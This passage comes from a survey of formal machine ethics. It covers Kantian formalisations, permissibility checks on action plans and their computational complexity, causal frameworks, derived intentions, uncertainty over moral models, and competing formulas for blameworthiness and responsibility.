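For the wider duties, Lindner and Bentzen add a "meritorious principle", which says to choose, among the actions that pass the check, one whose goals benefit the most people. This handles Kant's case of not helping a drowning person, but not his case of neglected talents. In their version of the second case, Bob could become a great artist and wonders whether he may be lazy and enjoy life instead. His laziness uses nobody merely as a means. Enjoying life and making art are both good for Bob, so each option has a goal that benefits one person, and the meritorious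 principle permits either.

Adding the public who would enjoy Bob's paintings to the model would break the tie. Lindner and Bentzen refuse to do this because Kant thought of this as a duty to oneself, so the model would give the right verdict for the wrong reason. Kant's own reason is that laziness fails to advance humanity, and they say they do not know what advancing humanity means beyond feeling happy. They report that their formalisation cannot handle the case.

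A small repair seems unlikely to help. One could add degrees to K, but someone would still have to decide that an undeveloped talent is a loss to its owner even if he doesn't mind, which is what Kant's argument was supposed to establish.

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) objects more broadly that Lindner and Bentzen ground moral evaluation in an "informal and subjective notion of affect". This is true of K, and of utilities too, because the modeller writes the entries and the program takes them as given. The 2026 paper avoids the problem by formalising a different formula of Kant's, the universal law, under which one must be able to will that the principle behind one's action becomes a law for everyone. Lindner and Bentzen still described that as an open problem in 2018. The newer work separates principles that contradict themselves once everyone follows them from principles that only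 conflict with what a rational agent must will, and uses the difference to sort strict duties from wide ones. Since Kant counts developing one's talents among the wide duties, this distinction looks like a better place to seek a solution than another entry in K. The paper lists causal agency models as future work.

### Judging a whole plan

All the models so far describe a single choice. A household robot makes a long series of choices, usually with the help of a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that gets from the present state to a goal. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner and colleagues study how the ethical checks work when applied to the whole sequence.

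Applying the ethical principles to each step of a plan separately gives bad results. A surgeon's first cut leaves the patient worse off than no cut, so a utilitarian check on that step alone would forbid it, which would prevent the operation. Judging the plan as a whole lets a later benefit justify an earlier harm.

The Kantian extension leaves the causal part of the model unchanged, but plans require replacing its structural equations with actions that have preconditions and effects, and with outside events that happen at fixed times. In the switch case, pulling the lever changes only the lever's position. At time 1 the trolley moves onto whichever track the lever selects, and at time 2 it kills whoever is there, so the bystander can save the five only by pulling at time 0. The model assigns utilities to actions and facts, and it has one goal for the whole plan instead of separate intentions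 for each action.

Two of the checks extend easily to plans. A plan passes the deontological check if none of its actions has negative utility. It passes the utilitarian check if no state the agent could reach has a higher total utility than the plan's final state.

Because only the final state counts, a plan that injures someone and then heals them scores the same as one that never injures them. Lindner and colleagues leave the modeller to add a fact such as "has been injured" that stays true until the plan ends. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) deals with time more directly by stating values in linear temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what holds always, eventually or until something else happens. A single formula in that language can state that nobody is ever injured.

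Someone also has to assign a moral value to every relevant action and fact. *Principles2Plan* (2025) presents a prototype in which a person and a large language model together turn broad principles such as beneficence into rules for a planner. The person stays involved because the interpretation of such principles depends on context and is often controversial.

### Skipping steps to find out what did the harm

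To find out whether a plan caused some harm, one has to ask what would have happened without parts of it. But later steps often depend on earlier ones. If a robot never unlocks the door, it cannot walk through it, and the rest of its plan is strictly speaking no longer a plan. Lindner and colleagues therefore replace the removed step with an empty action and let the rest run. The robot performs each later step if its preconditions hold and skips it otherwise. Some of the steps it performs may have different effects than before.

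The do-no-harm principle uses this method. A plan is permissible if and only if every bad fact in its final state would still hold whichever steps one skipped, in any combination. Pulling the lever fails, because the one workman would live if the bystander skipped it. Pushing the heavy man fails for the same reason. Doing nothing always passes, as there is nothing to skip. (The stricter Asimovian principle also forbids standing by when the agent could prevent the harm.)

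The test must consider skipping several steps together as well as one at a time. Suppose a robot gives a patient two doses of a drug, each lethal on its own. Skipping either dose leaves the patient dead, so removing one step at a time would reveal no harmful step. Skipping both saves the patient, so the plan fails the test, as it should. Lindner and colleagues also consider a plan in which one step removes an existing harm and a later step brings it back. The final state is no worse than the initial one, but skipping only the later step would have left everyone better off, so this plan fails too. They contrast this with an earlier do-no-harm principle by Weld and Etzioni (1994), which permits any harm that was there from the beginning.

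Skipping steps doesn't help if the backup cause lies outside the plan. The man who had already taken poison when the agent shot him dies whichever steps one skips, so the shooting passes the test. The test therefore fixes this weakness of but-for causation only when the backup is one of the agent's own actions.

A second test, do-no-instrumental-harm, allows harm as a side effect but not as a means. A bad fact is a means to the goal if the plan, with all its actions kept, no longer reaches the goal once that fact is deleted from the effects of some of them. On the footbridge, deleting "the man is dead on the track" from the effects of the push leaves him on the bridge, and the five die. In the switch case, the five still survive when the workman's death is deleted, so his death is a side effect.

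Again one has to try different combinations of deletions, as two small examples from Lindner and colleagues show. In the first, a plan lights a room with both a lamp and a candle, which makes an object visible. Deleting the light from only one source makes no difference, so one has to delete both to see that light was the means. In the second, a plan presses a toggle switch twice. Deleting both presses doesn't change the lamp's final state, so one has to delete just a single press.

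Lindner and colleagues construct a plan that passes do-no-harm but fails do-no-instrumental-harm, even though the second test sounds weaker. A variant of the footbridge case has the same structure. Suppose the bridge is about to collapse and will drop the heavy man to his death on the track just after the trolley has gone by. He dies whatever the agent does, so pushing him a minute early passes do-no-harm. It fails do-no-instrumental-harm because the rescue still depends on his lying on the track in time. People who think it wrong to use a dying man in this way will want do-no-instrumental-harm, while do-no-harm suits those who care only about whether he ends up worse off.

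Double effect for plans requires a plan to pass the deontological check and do-no-instrumental-harm, its goal to contain something good and nothing bad, and its final state to have positive total utility. The last condition differs from the single-action version, which adds up only what the action causes. Suppose that ten people die in an accident elsewhere that the bystander cannot affect, and that the model assigns their deaths a total utility of −10. Throwing the switch then leads to a final state worth −6 instead of +4, so double effect for plans forbids it. The single-action version would not count the accident. A modeller can avoid the problem by leaving out facts that the agent cannot change, but the definition doesn't require this.

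Ranking plans by how harmful they are raises another difficulty. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three tuberculosis treatments that form a circle when ranked by a popular counterfactual definition of harm: B is less harmful than A, C is less harmful than B, and C is more harmful than A. The do-no-harm test avoids this problem because it compares a plan only with cut-down versions of itself and returns a yes or a no. But a robot that must reach its goal, and cannot do so harmlessly, needs some way to rank its options. Sawant and Stensrud recommend ranking by expected utility, which would bring a utilitarian calculation back into a principle meant to avoid one.

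### How hard each principle is to check

A computer can run any of these checks almost instantly when there is a single choice with a short list of options. Lindner and colleagues prove how much the difficulty of checking a plan varies between principles.

A problem takes linear time if the work of solving it grows in proportion to the size of the input. A problem is in the class co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, though finding the proof may take a very long time. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class. Most computer scientists believe that co-NP-complete problems have no fast general method and that PSPACE-complete problems are harder still, but nobody has proved either.

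| Principle | What would show that a plan fails | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | one bad action in the plan | linear time |
| Do-no-harm | a set of steps that one could skip to avoid a harm | co-NP-complete |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | a set of harmful effects whose deletion defeats the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | such a set of effects, or the failure of a simpler condition | co-NP-complete |
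| Utilitarian | any other plan with a better final state | PSPACE-complete |

The deontological check goes through the plan once and looks up a number for each action. The do-no-harm check has to consider combinations of steps to skip, and a plan with 30 steps has more than a billion of them. Lindner and colleagues prove that no shortcut exists in general, given the usual assumptions about complexity classes. Their proof uses the standard logic puzzle of finding truth values that make a long formula true. They build a plan in which each of the early steps makes one variable true. Skipping a step leaves its variable false, so choosing which steps to skip amounts to choosing truth values, and the harm disappears only if the choice solves the puzzle. Any fast method for do-no-harm would therefore solve all such puzzles fast. Double effect is hard to check because of its condition on means; its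 other conditions are quick to check.

The utilitarian check has to compare the plan with everything else the agent could have done. A better alternative might need vastly more steps than the plan under review, so even the evidence against a plan can be too long to write down. Checking one plan for utilitarian permissibility is as hard as planning itself, because any planning problem can be turned into such a check by adding two prizes worth 1 each. The agent can pick up the first immediately, but the second is available only once the problem is solved. The plan "pick up the first prize and stop" is then permissible for a utilitarian if and only if the original problem has no solution.

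This reverses the order one might expect from single choices, where the utilitarian check needs only outcomes, while double effect also needs intentions and causal links. Double effect requires more information about the plan being judged but no comparison with alternative plans, whose number grows rapidly as actions are added. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, counts these alternatives for an agent who can perform each available action at most once. Four actions give 15 combinations, or 64 sequences if order matters. By the same formulas, ten actions give 1,023 combinations and nearly ten million sequences.

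Stenseke concludes from this and many similar results that perfect moral machines are impossible. That is too strong if it suggests that the checks are useless in practice, because the results concern the worst case, and he grants that small problems remain manageable. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) addresses a related problem, defining harm through actual causation instead of but-for causation. Deciding whether an action harms someone then becomes DP-complete, a level that combines an NP search for facts showing that the action was a cause with a co-NP check that the cause contains nothing superfluous. The paper nevertheless argues that complexity is unlikely to be a major obstacle, since large real cases tend to have symmetries that simplify them.

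Stenseke and Balkenius (2022), in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, report that the 2020 journal version of the work on plans confirms linear time for deontology, whether it judges acts or goals, and PSPACE-completeness for utilitarianism. They say this conflicts with a 2005 analysis by C. J. Reynolds, in which both theories need exponential time in the worst case. The results must differ at least partly because the problems are different. The deontological check on plans is fast because the modeller has already decided which acts are bad, and a program that had to work this out itself would have far more to do.

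Stenseke and Balkenius ran three simple programs on ten simulated situations whose actions had random values between −40 and +40. One program tried every action and then, at each later decision, compared all the recorded values to pick the best. Another also tried every action, but stored the best one as a rule for next time. Both ended up choosing equally well, but the one with rules used a twentieth of the resources. Following its rules took few resources because the program had already calculated the consequences when it formed them.

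A user can also narrow the search by naming the alternative they care about. In the system from *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, a user who dislikes a care robot's plan to lie suggests begging instead. The planner must then produce a plan that includes begging, and the program checks both plans under the same principle. The comparison answers the user's question, but it does not show that either plan is the best available.

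### Separate modules for action, causation and ethics

In the work on plans, the test for causation is part of the definition of each principle, so anyone who prefers a different theory of causation has to rewrite do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm and double effect. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) separates the causal test from the principles in a framework called ACE, for action, causality and ethics. The action module computes what happens, the causal module identifies which events caused which, and the ethical module applies a principle to the result.

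They give causation its own module because of overdetermination, in which more than one event would have been enough for the outcome. For example, a village takes its drinking water from a river, and the treatment plant fails if pollution reaches a certain threshold. A factory that makes connected speakers and a factory that makes life-saving medicines both discharge into the lake upstream, and either discharge is enough to reach the threshold. An automated agent runs each factory. If both agents start production at the same time, both would pass the do-no-harm test on plans, because the village would still lose its water if only one agent's step were skipped.

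Sarmiento and colleagues instead use a formal version of legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. When the factories start together, both count as causes. When the speaker factory starts a few hours earlier, only it counts, because its discharge has already cut off the water. These verdicts seem right, and the ethical module can then take into account that one factory makes medicines and the other a luxury. The framework still assumes that time moves in discrete steps and that the outcomes of actions are certain.

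A separate action module also discourages the common shortcut of making "kills one person" a built-in effect of pulling the lever. Sarmiento and colleagues object that this treats pulling the lever like shooting someone. In their approach, the lever moves the trolley, and the causal module has to trace the death back to the pulling of the lever. The method also handles the case where a hitman shoots the workman before the trolley arrives, whereas a program that only compared the situation before and after would attribute the death to the bystander.

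Lindner and colleagues criticised a 2015 version of Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia's framework for identifying causes by simple syntactic means rather than by considering what would otherwise have happened. In *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (2018), the group partly answers this criticism. They first trace causes through the preconditions and effects of events. They then run alternative scenarios to check whether the outcome would have come about if the agent had not acted, whether anything else could have led to it, whether it was avoidable at all, and whether the agent made it unavoidable.

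They also divide causal relations into four types. An event can help to bring something about or stop it from happening, and the thing in question can be an automatic event or somebody's free choice:

| | Automatic event | Someone's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Brings it about | causes | enables |
| Stops it | prevents | excludes |

If John harms Sam, John causes the harm. If John instead tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, Pat causes the harm and John enables Pat's action. Responsibility passes along a chain of "causes" relations, but Berreby and colleagues decline to extend this to the other three relations because that would mean taking sides in philosophical disputes.

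Newer theories of causation could in principle fit into such a framework. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) defines causes within a history of actions that leads to a goal. It contains no ethics and suggests robot programming as an application. But changing the causal module may require changing the ethical principles too. HERA's double-effect formula has only one causal relation, and John's tip-off is a but-for cause of the harm to Sam if Pat could not have found Sam without it. Anyone who moves that formula into a framework that separates causing from enabling must decide whether a harm the agent merely enabled should count against the plan.

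## Intention, uncertainty and degrees of responsibility

The checks described so far rely on the modeller to specify the agent's intentions or goals, treat the outcome of every option as certain, and return only "permitted" or "forbidden". In real cases, people disagree about what an agent intended, act without knowing what will happen, and blame one another to different degrees. Several researchers have tried to relax these assumptions, but mostly one at a time, and their proposals do not yet combine into a single better model.

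### Intentions supplied by the modeller

In HERA, someone has to list what the agent intends, as Lindner and colleagues do for the switch case. HERA's formal restrictions on this list do not test whether it is true.

Suppose the bystander hates the workman and throws the switch partly in order to kill him. If the modeller lists only the rescue as an intended outcome, the bystander passes the double-effect check, just as a well-meaning one would. If the modeller also lists the death, the bystander fails the condition that the agent intends nothing bad. The equations and the moral values are the same in both cases, so the modeller cannot use them to tell which list is right. The designer of a robot with explicitly programmed goals may know what it intends, but the modeller has to guess the intentions of a person or of a machine that learned its behaviour.

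*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025) uses a language model to rank the causes in a story by responsibility. The model is instructed to consider only whether a cause violated a norm and whether the behaviour was intended. Intention is still an input, as it is in HERA.

### Intentions derived from the agent's preferences

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner derive intentions instead. Their idea is that an agent intends an outcome if the agent would have had no reason to act had that outcome been settled anyway. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility, and here utility measures what the agent wants. The test goes as follows:

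1. Work out what value a consequence has if the agent performs the chosen action.
2. Intervene to fix the consequence at that value, and calculate how good an alternative action would then be.
3. If the alternative is now at least as good as the chosen action, the agent intended to affect that consequence.

Here, HERA's numbers for the switch case represent the preferences of a bystander who wants fewer deaths. Throwing the switch is worth +4. The table gives the value of refraining once a particular fact is settled. If that value is +4 or more, the bystander who throws the switch intends that fact. The table includes two models of the loop case, one with separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, and one with a variable only for his death.

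| Settled in advance | Switch | Loop, hit and death separate | Loop, death only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| The five survive | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| The one dies | −6 | −6 | +4 |
| The trolley hits the one | not in the model | +4 | not in the model |

In the switch case, a bystander who knew that the five would survive anyway would rather leave the switch alone. If the one man were going to die anyway, the bystander would still have reason to pull the switch, because the five would still be in danger. The bystander therefore intends the rescue but not the death.

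If the model of the loop case has separate variables for the hit and the death, the bystander intends the trolley to hit the man, since the hit is what stops it. The bystander does not intend the death, because even if the man were certain to die in some other way, the trolley would still kill the five unless it hit him. In the model with only one variable, the death itself stops the trolley, so the bystander intends it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this model suits someone who cannot imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him.

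The full definition tests sets of consequences, because testing them one at a time can miss intended ones. In one example, Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus's death were already settled, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so testing each death separately would imply that he intends neither. If both deaths were settled, refraining would be as good as planting the bomb, so he intends both. The set must also be minimal. Otherwise the workman's death in the switch case would count as intended, because settling it together with the rescue makes refraining worth +4.

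The other refinement separates intending to affect something from intending the result that follows. Suppose a surgeon removes part of a patient's lung to treat cancer, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but under the definition, the intended outcome is the best result the surgeon considered possible, which is the cure. This works less well when the best result is very unlikely. Someone who buys a lottery ticket would count as intending to win five million dollars, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner agree that "hopes" is a better word.

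Derived intentions include means as well as ends, unlike the lists in HERA's examples. The care robot's list contains the lie and Mr Smith's health, but by the 2018 definition the robot also intends Mr Smith's false belief, because it would gain nothing by telling him the story about the junkyard if he already believed it. The lie would then fail double effect's condition on intentions as well as the one on means. The push in the earlier footbridge model would also fail both conditions, because the man's death is what saves the five.

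A double-effect check that uses derived intentions needs two sets of utilities, one for what the agent wants and one for what is morally good. In the model, the bystander who hates the workman intends his death only if the death has positive utility in the bystander's own preferences. If the modeller used the moral utilities for both purposes, a harm could count as intended only as a means to something better, and the model could not represent an agent who pursues a harm for its own sake.

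### Why the derivation needs a reference set

When an agent has more than two options, someone has to decide which alternatives to compare its action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call these alternatives the reference set, and they show by example that it should not always include every other option.

Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund one of two programmes or do nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1.

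| Option | Schools | Clinics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Programme 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reference set contains both alternatives, the definition implies that he intends to support only the schools when he chooses programme 1, though it seems obvious that he intends to support the clinics too. With five schools settled in advance, programme 2 would be worth 9, which is more than 8, so the schools alone pass the test. With four clinics settled, programme 2 would be worth only 5, so the clinics alone fail. Since the schools pass alone, adding the clinics is superfluous.

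If the reference set contains only "nothing", Daniel intends both outcomes, as expected. Doing nothing is worth 5 when only the five schools are settled, 4 when only the four clinics are settled, and 9 when both are.

Comparing every action only with doing nothing fails in other cases. Suppose an agent can save George, or save both Tom and Jim but ruin a pair of new shoes. The agent values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and subtracts 1 for the trouble of any rescue. Saving George is worth 9 and saving the other two is worth 8.5, so the agent saves George. If this action is compared only with doing nothing, the agent intends only to save George. The wish to protect the shoes appears only if the reference set also includes saving Tom and Jim, because that rescue would be worth 19 if the shoes were safe.

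Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including the default action and, where relevant, whatever society regards as the moral choice. This is sensible, but the derivation still depends on the modeller's judgment, and an agent's intentions come to depend partly on what other people expected the agent to do. In another of their examples, someone takes a job that pays as well as the expected one and impresses his girlfriend more. He intends both to earn the money and to impress her if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is the expected job.

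Even so, a derived intention is harder to tamper with than a list of intentions. To hide a bad intention, a modeller has to change the preferences, the equations or the reference set, and any of those changes may affect other results.

### A logic with belief and intention operators

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, treat intention as a basic notion in their logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus. It extends a standard logic for how events change the world over time with operators for an agent's knowledge, beliefs, desires, intentions and obligations. The formula I(a, t, φ) means that at time t agent a intends φ to hold. A program tries to prove that an action meets each condition of double effect.

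The modeller can state an agent's intentions as premises, or the program can derive them from the agent's duties. In the trolley simulation, the modeller states that the agent ought to save the two people on the track. If the agent has this duty, believes that it does, and knows that it is in the trolley situation, the program can use a rule of the logic to derive that the agent intends to save them. This rule suits a robot designed to do its duty better than it suits people, who can recognise a duty and ignore it.

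The program confirms that neither switching nor pushing is forbidden, and that the agent intends something good. The condition on bad intentions is met whenever the premises do not prove that the agent intends harm. A modeller who leaves a bad intention out of the premises therefore gets the same favourable result as one who leaves it off HERA's list.

Switching and pushing differ only on the condition about means. To test whether a harm is a means, the program deletes every premise that mentions the people or things involved in the harm and checks whether the good effect still follows. This test resembles Thomson's question about the workman who vanishes. It would also count the man on the loop as a means whether or not the model separates the hit from the death, because deleting him removes both. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition far from perfect, and it gives odd results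 when the harm and the good effect involve the same object.

They also argue that no one can infer an agent's intentions from its utilities. Suppose two self-driving cars have the same utilities and available actions, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Both must hit either a dog or a human, and both hit the dog. Only the car that did not intend to kill the dog satisfies double effect.

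This is a good objection to deriving intentions from moral values, but less so to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's method. A car that likes killing dogs presumably values a dead dog, and their utilities would include that. A dead human might have a utility of −10 for both cars, and a dead dog +1 for the car that likes killing dogs and −1 for the other. If the human were safe either way, the ordinary car would have no reason to hit the dog. The other car would still have one, and the test implies that it intends the dog's death as well as the human's survival. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's second example is that most people value a million dollars without intending to win it, because they think it is out of reach. The 2018 definition takes the agent's probabilities into account, so it does not attribute that intention to someone who does nothing to win the money.

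An explicit operator is still useful for principles that depend on what an agent knows or believes. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* allows harm as a means if the agent knows that only the agent will suffer it. Someone who jumps from the footbridge to stop the trolley could then satisfy double effect, but someone who pushes another person could not. HERA's formula cannot make that exception because its model represents neither knowledge nor who suffers the harm.

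Intentions are hard to check from outside, whichever method supplies them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think it impossible to verify that a system follows the doctrine of double effect if it is a complete black box, revealing only its inputs and actions. A verifier could ask the system to report its intentions but would have to trust the report. In their view, verification requires access at least to the system's intentions and to what it treats as forbidden.

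### Probabilities over several models

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's 2017 logic cannot handle uncertainty. The HERA paper from the same year handles it with what Lindner and colleagues call a doxastic (belief-related) causal agency model, which is a set of ordinary causal agency models, each with a probability.

Their example is a puzzle from Stuart Armstrong called "cake or death". A robot can kill three people or bake them a cake, and it does not know which of these is good. Cake is worth +1 or −1, and the three deaths are worth +3 or −3, which makes four possible models that the robot at first considers equally likely.

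The robot then observes somebody praising a cake. It assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and a bad thing with probability 0.2, and it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the probability of each model by the probability of the observation in that model, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Next, the robot observes somebody condemning a death and makes the same kind of assumption about condemnation.

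| Model | Utilitarian check permits | At first | After praise for cake | After condemnation of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake bad, deaths bad | baking | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Cake good, deaths bad | baking | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Cake bad, deaths good | killing | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Cake good, deaths good | killing | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The robot's belief that an action is permissible is the total probability of the models in which the check permits it. Its belief that baking is permissible under the utilitarian check starts at 0.50 (0.25 + 0.25). It stays at 0.50 (0.10 + 0.40) after the praise, then rises to 0.80 (0.16 + 0.64) after the condemnation.

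The praise makes no difference to the utilitarian check because the deaths always outweigh the cake. Killing is best if deaths are good and baking is best if they are bad, whether the cake is good or bad. The double-effect check does not compare the options, so under it the robot's belief in baking rises from 0.50 to 0.80 as soon as the robot hears the praise. Under the Pareto check, the belief rises from 0.75 to 0.90 and then to 0.96. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing whether utilitarian people also find the praise less informative.

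Lindner and colleagues' method handles uncertainty only about values. The models in a set could in principle have different equations or intentions, but all four models here have the same ones, and praise and condemnation are evidence only about what is good. They leave uncertainty about causes and intentions to future work, so the method does not yet cover a robot that is unsure whether the switch works.

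The belief score also ignores the size of the possible gains and losses. Suppose a robot is 90 per cent sure that telling a joke is worth +1 and 10 per cent sure that it is worth −1,000, while staying silent is worth 0. Under the utilitarian check, its belief that the joke is permissible is 0.90, yet the joke's expected utility is −99.1. The cake example has a milder form of this problem. After the praise, the expected utility is +0.6 for baking and 0 for killing, so a robot that maximised expected utility would already choose the cake, while the belief score remains at 0.50 for both actions. A robot could use the score to report how confident it is in a verdict, but it should not choose an action just because the score is high.

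Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make the opposite choice, giving their agent one set of utilities but assigning probabilities to different equations and background facts. The agent can therefore be unsure whether a lever works, but not whether death is bad. They concede that real agents do not have complete probabilities and utilities, and that maximising expected utility may not be the right rule. They suggest trying sets of probabilities, or other rules such as choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad.

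The model also needs probabilities. In *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, Hammond and Belle (2018) learn them from records of past decisions, using a type of model that can compute probabilities quickly. They can also learn the utilities, by assuming that people choose an option more often the higher its expected utility. This saves a great deal of work, but if people often make a bad choice, the program may wrongly infer that the choice has high expected utility.

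### A formula for blameworthiness

With probabilities available, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can define how blameworthy an agent is for a particular outcome. Let a be what the agent did, a′ an alternative, and φ the outcome. The first step is to measure how much more likely a made the outcome:

δ = Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′), or 0 if this is negative.

The second step is to reduce the result if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

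blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N.

The extra cost is 0 if a′ costs no more than a. N is larger than the cost of any action, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest score across all the alternatives, and it lies between 0 and 1.

In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die unless the agent pulls a lever. If the agent pulls it, five of them still die, but the sixth dies with probability 0.2. An agent who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths, because those people would die either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say only that the agent has some degree of blameworthiness for the sixth death. If pulling the lever is no more burdensome than doing nothing, their formula gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

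Now suppose that pulling the lever would break the agent's arm, at a cost of 30. With N = 100, the score falls to 0.8 × 70/100 = 0.56. With N = 300, it would be 0.72. The formula does not determine N, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective. The discount is meant for cases like Bob's, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but most people would not blame him.

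Under the formula, the bystander in the switch case is fully blameworthy for the workman's death, even though the bystander saved five people and, by the same paper's definition, did not intend the death. The workman certainly dies if the bystander throws the switch and certainly lives otherwise, so δ is 1. Refraining would have taken no effort and put the bystander in no danger, so there is no discount.

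This happens because the formula is applied to one outcome at a time and does not include intention, so the five rescued people do not affect the score for the one death. A bystander who refrained would be fully blameworthy for the five deaths and not at all for the one. The formula's costs do not change this, since they are meant to cover burdens of the act itself, such as difficulty, danger or emotional upheaval.

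Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that their "blameworthy" may be closer to what others call "responsible". On that reading the result is reasonable, because the bystander did make a difference to whether the workman lived or died. But a high score alone cannot mean that the action was wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as separate parts of moral responsibility, and say it is unclear how to combine the last two.

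Praise needs a different formula. If Bob could have shot Tom but didn't, his restraint scores 1 for Tom's survival, yet it would be strange to praise him for that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore measure praise against a default action, such as doing nothing, and give no praise for unintended outcomes. An agent can thus deserve blame for a side effect, but not praise.

A driver who has had several beers may sincerely believe that an accident is unlikely, and a doctor who never read the warnings may believe that a drug is safe. In such cases, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities the person ought to have had instead of the person's own. The modeller chooses which probabilities to enter into the definition, so a dispute about negligence becomes a dispute about that choice.

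### Sharing responsibility among several causes

The formula works poorly when many people contribute to the same outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. If each is confident that the others will overfish, each has a blameworthiness close to 0. The group, considered as one agent, has a blameworthiness close to 1 because the fishermen could have prevented the collapse together. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using an earlier definition to divide the group's blameworthiness among the individuals.

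That definition comes from Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*. If an event is an actual cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other facts that one would have to change to make the event a but-for cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six votes was already decisive, so k is 0 and each voter's responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

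These degrees of responsibility do not add up to a fixed total. The sum is 6 for six voters with responsibility 1 each, and less than 2 for eleven voters with 1/6 each. Someone who wanted to divide a fine among the fishermen would have to rescale the numbers.

Responsibility in this sense depends on the facts, whether or not the agent knew them. To account for what the agent knew, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the responsibility an agent should expect to have, given the agent's information. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10.

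Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their measure. They say President Truman was undoubtedly partly responsible, and to blame, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed.

### Beckers's rival account

If all ten marksmen have live bullets and each is certain that the other nine will fire, no marksman can change the prisoner's chances by holding fire. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula therefore gives each of them a blameworthiness of 0. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, finds it unacceptable that nobody would be responsible for the death.

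Beckers considers an alternative from the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who compare the probabilities that the agent's actions will *cause* the outcome. This makes the marksmen responsible, since those who hold their fire do not cause the death. But Beckers gives a counterexample in which a bomb has two switches, either of which will set it off. An assassin believes with probability 0.6 that his colleague will turn on the first switch, and turns on the second to make sure.

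If the colleague's switch is on and the assassin leaves his own off, the wiring activates an extra detonator, so his inaction would count as one of the causes of the explosion. Leaving his switch off therefore gives him a 0.6 chance of being a cause. If he turns it on, he is a cause only when the colleague's switch is off, which has a probability of 0.4. By turning it on, he guarantees the explosion but minimises his chance of being a cause of it, so Braham and van Hees's condition would clear him.

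Beckers therefore ranks the two considerations. An agent is responsible for an outcome if the agent's action caused it and, by the agent's own beliefs, some alternative would have

- made the outcome less likely, or
- left the outcome equally likely but made it less likely that the agent would cause it.

The assassin is responsible because he raised the probability of the explosion from 0.6 to 1. The marksmen are responsible because each could have avoided causing the death without making it more likely.

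Beckers also replaces Halpern and Pearl's theory of causation. He starts from the NESS test, which Sarmiento and colleagues also use, and adds a requirement that some alternative to the event would not have produced the outcome by the same causal path. He supports the change with two examples. In the first, a new version of the gun-loading story, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner because B did not. Halpern's 2015 definition makes A's loading part of a cause of the death, although nobody fired that gun. In the second, from Rosenberg and Glymour, a gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in shooting someone, and they all fire at once. The 2015 definition counts only the leader as a cause. Beckers's definition avoids both results, which are good reasons not to build a theory of responsibility on the 2015 definition alone.

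His degree of responsibility adds two numbers, both measured against the best alternative. One is the increase in the probability of the outcome, and the other is the increase in the probability of causing it, multiplied by a weight α that he leaves open. The three approaches compare as follows, assuming equal costs and certainty that the other marksmen will fire:

| Case | Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Chockler and Halpern's blame | Beckers |
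|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing the switch, for the one death | 1 | 1 | 1 + α |
| Ten marksmen, one live bullet | 0.1 each | 0.1 each | 0.1 + 0.1α for the one with the bullet, 0 for the rest |
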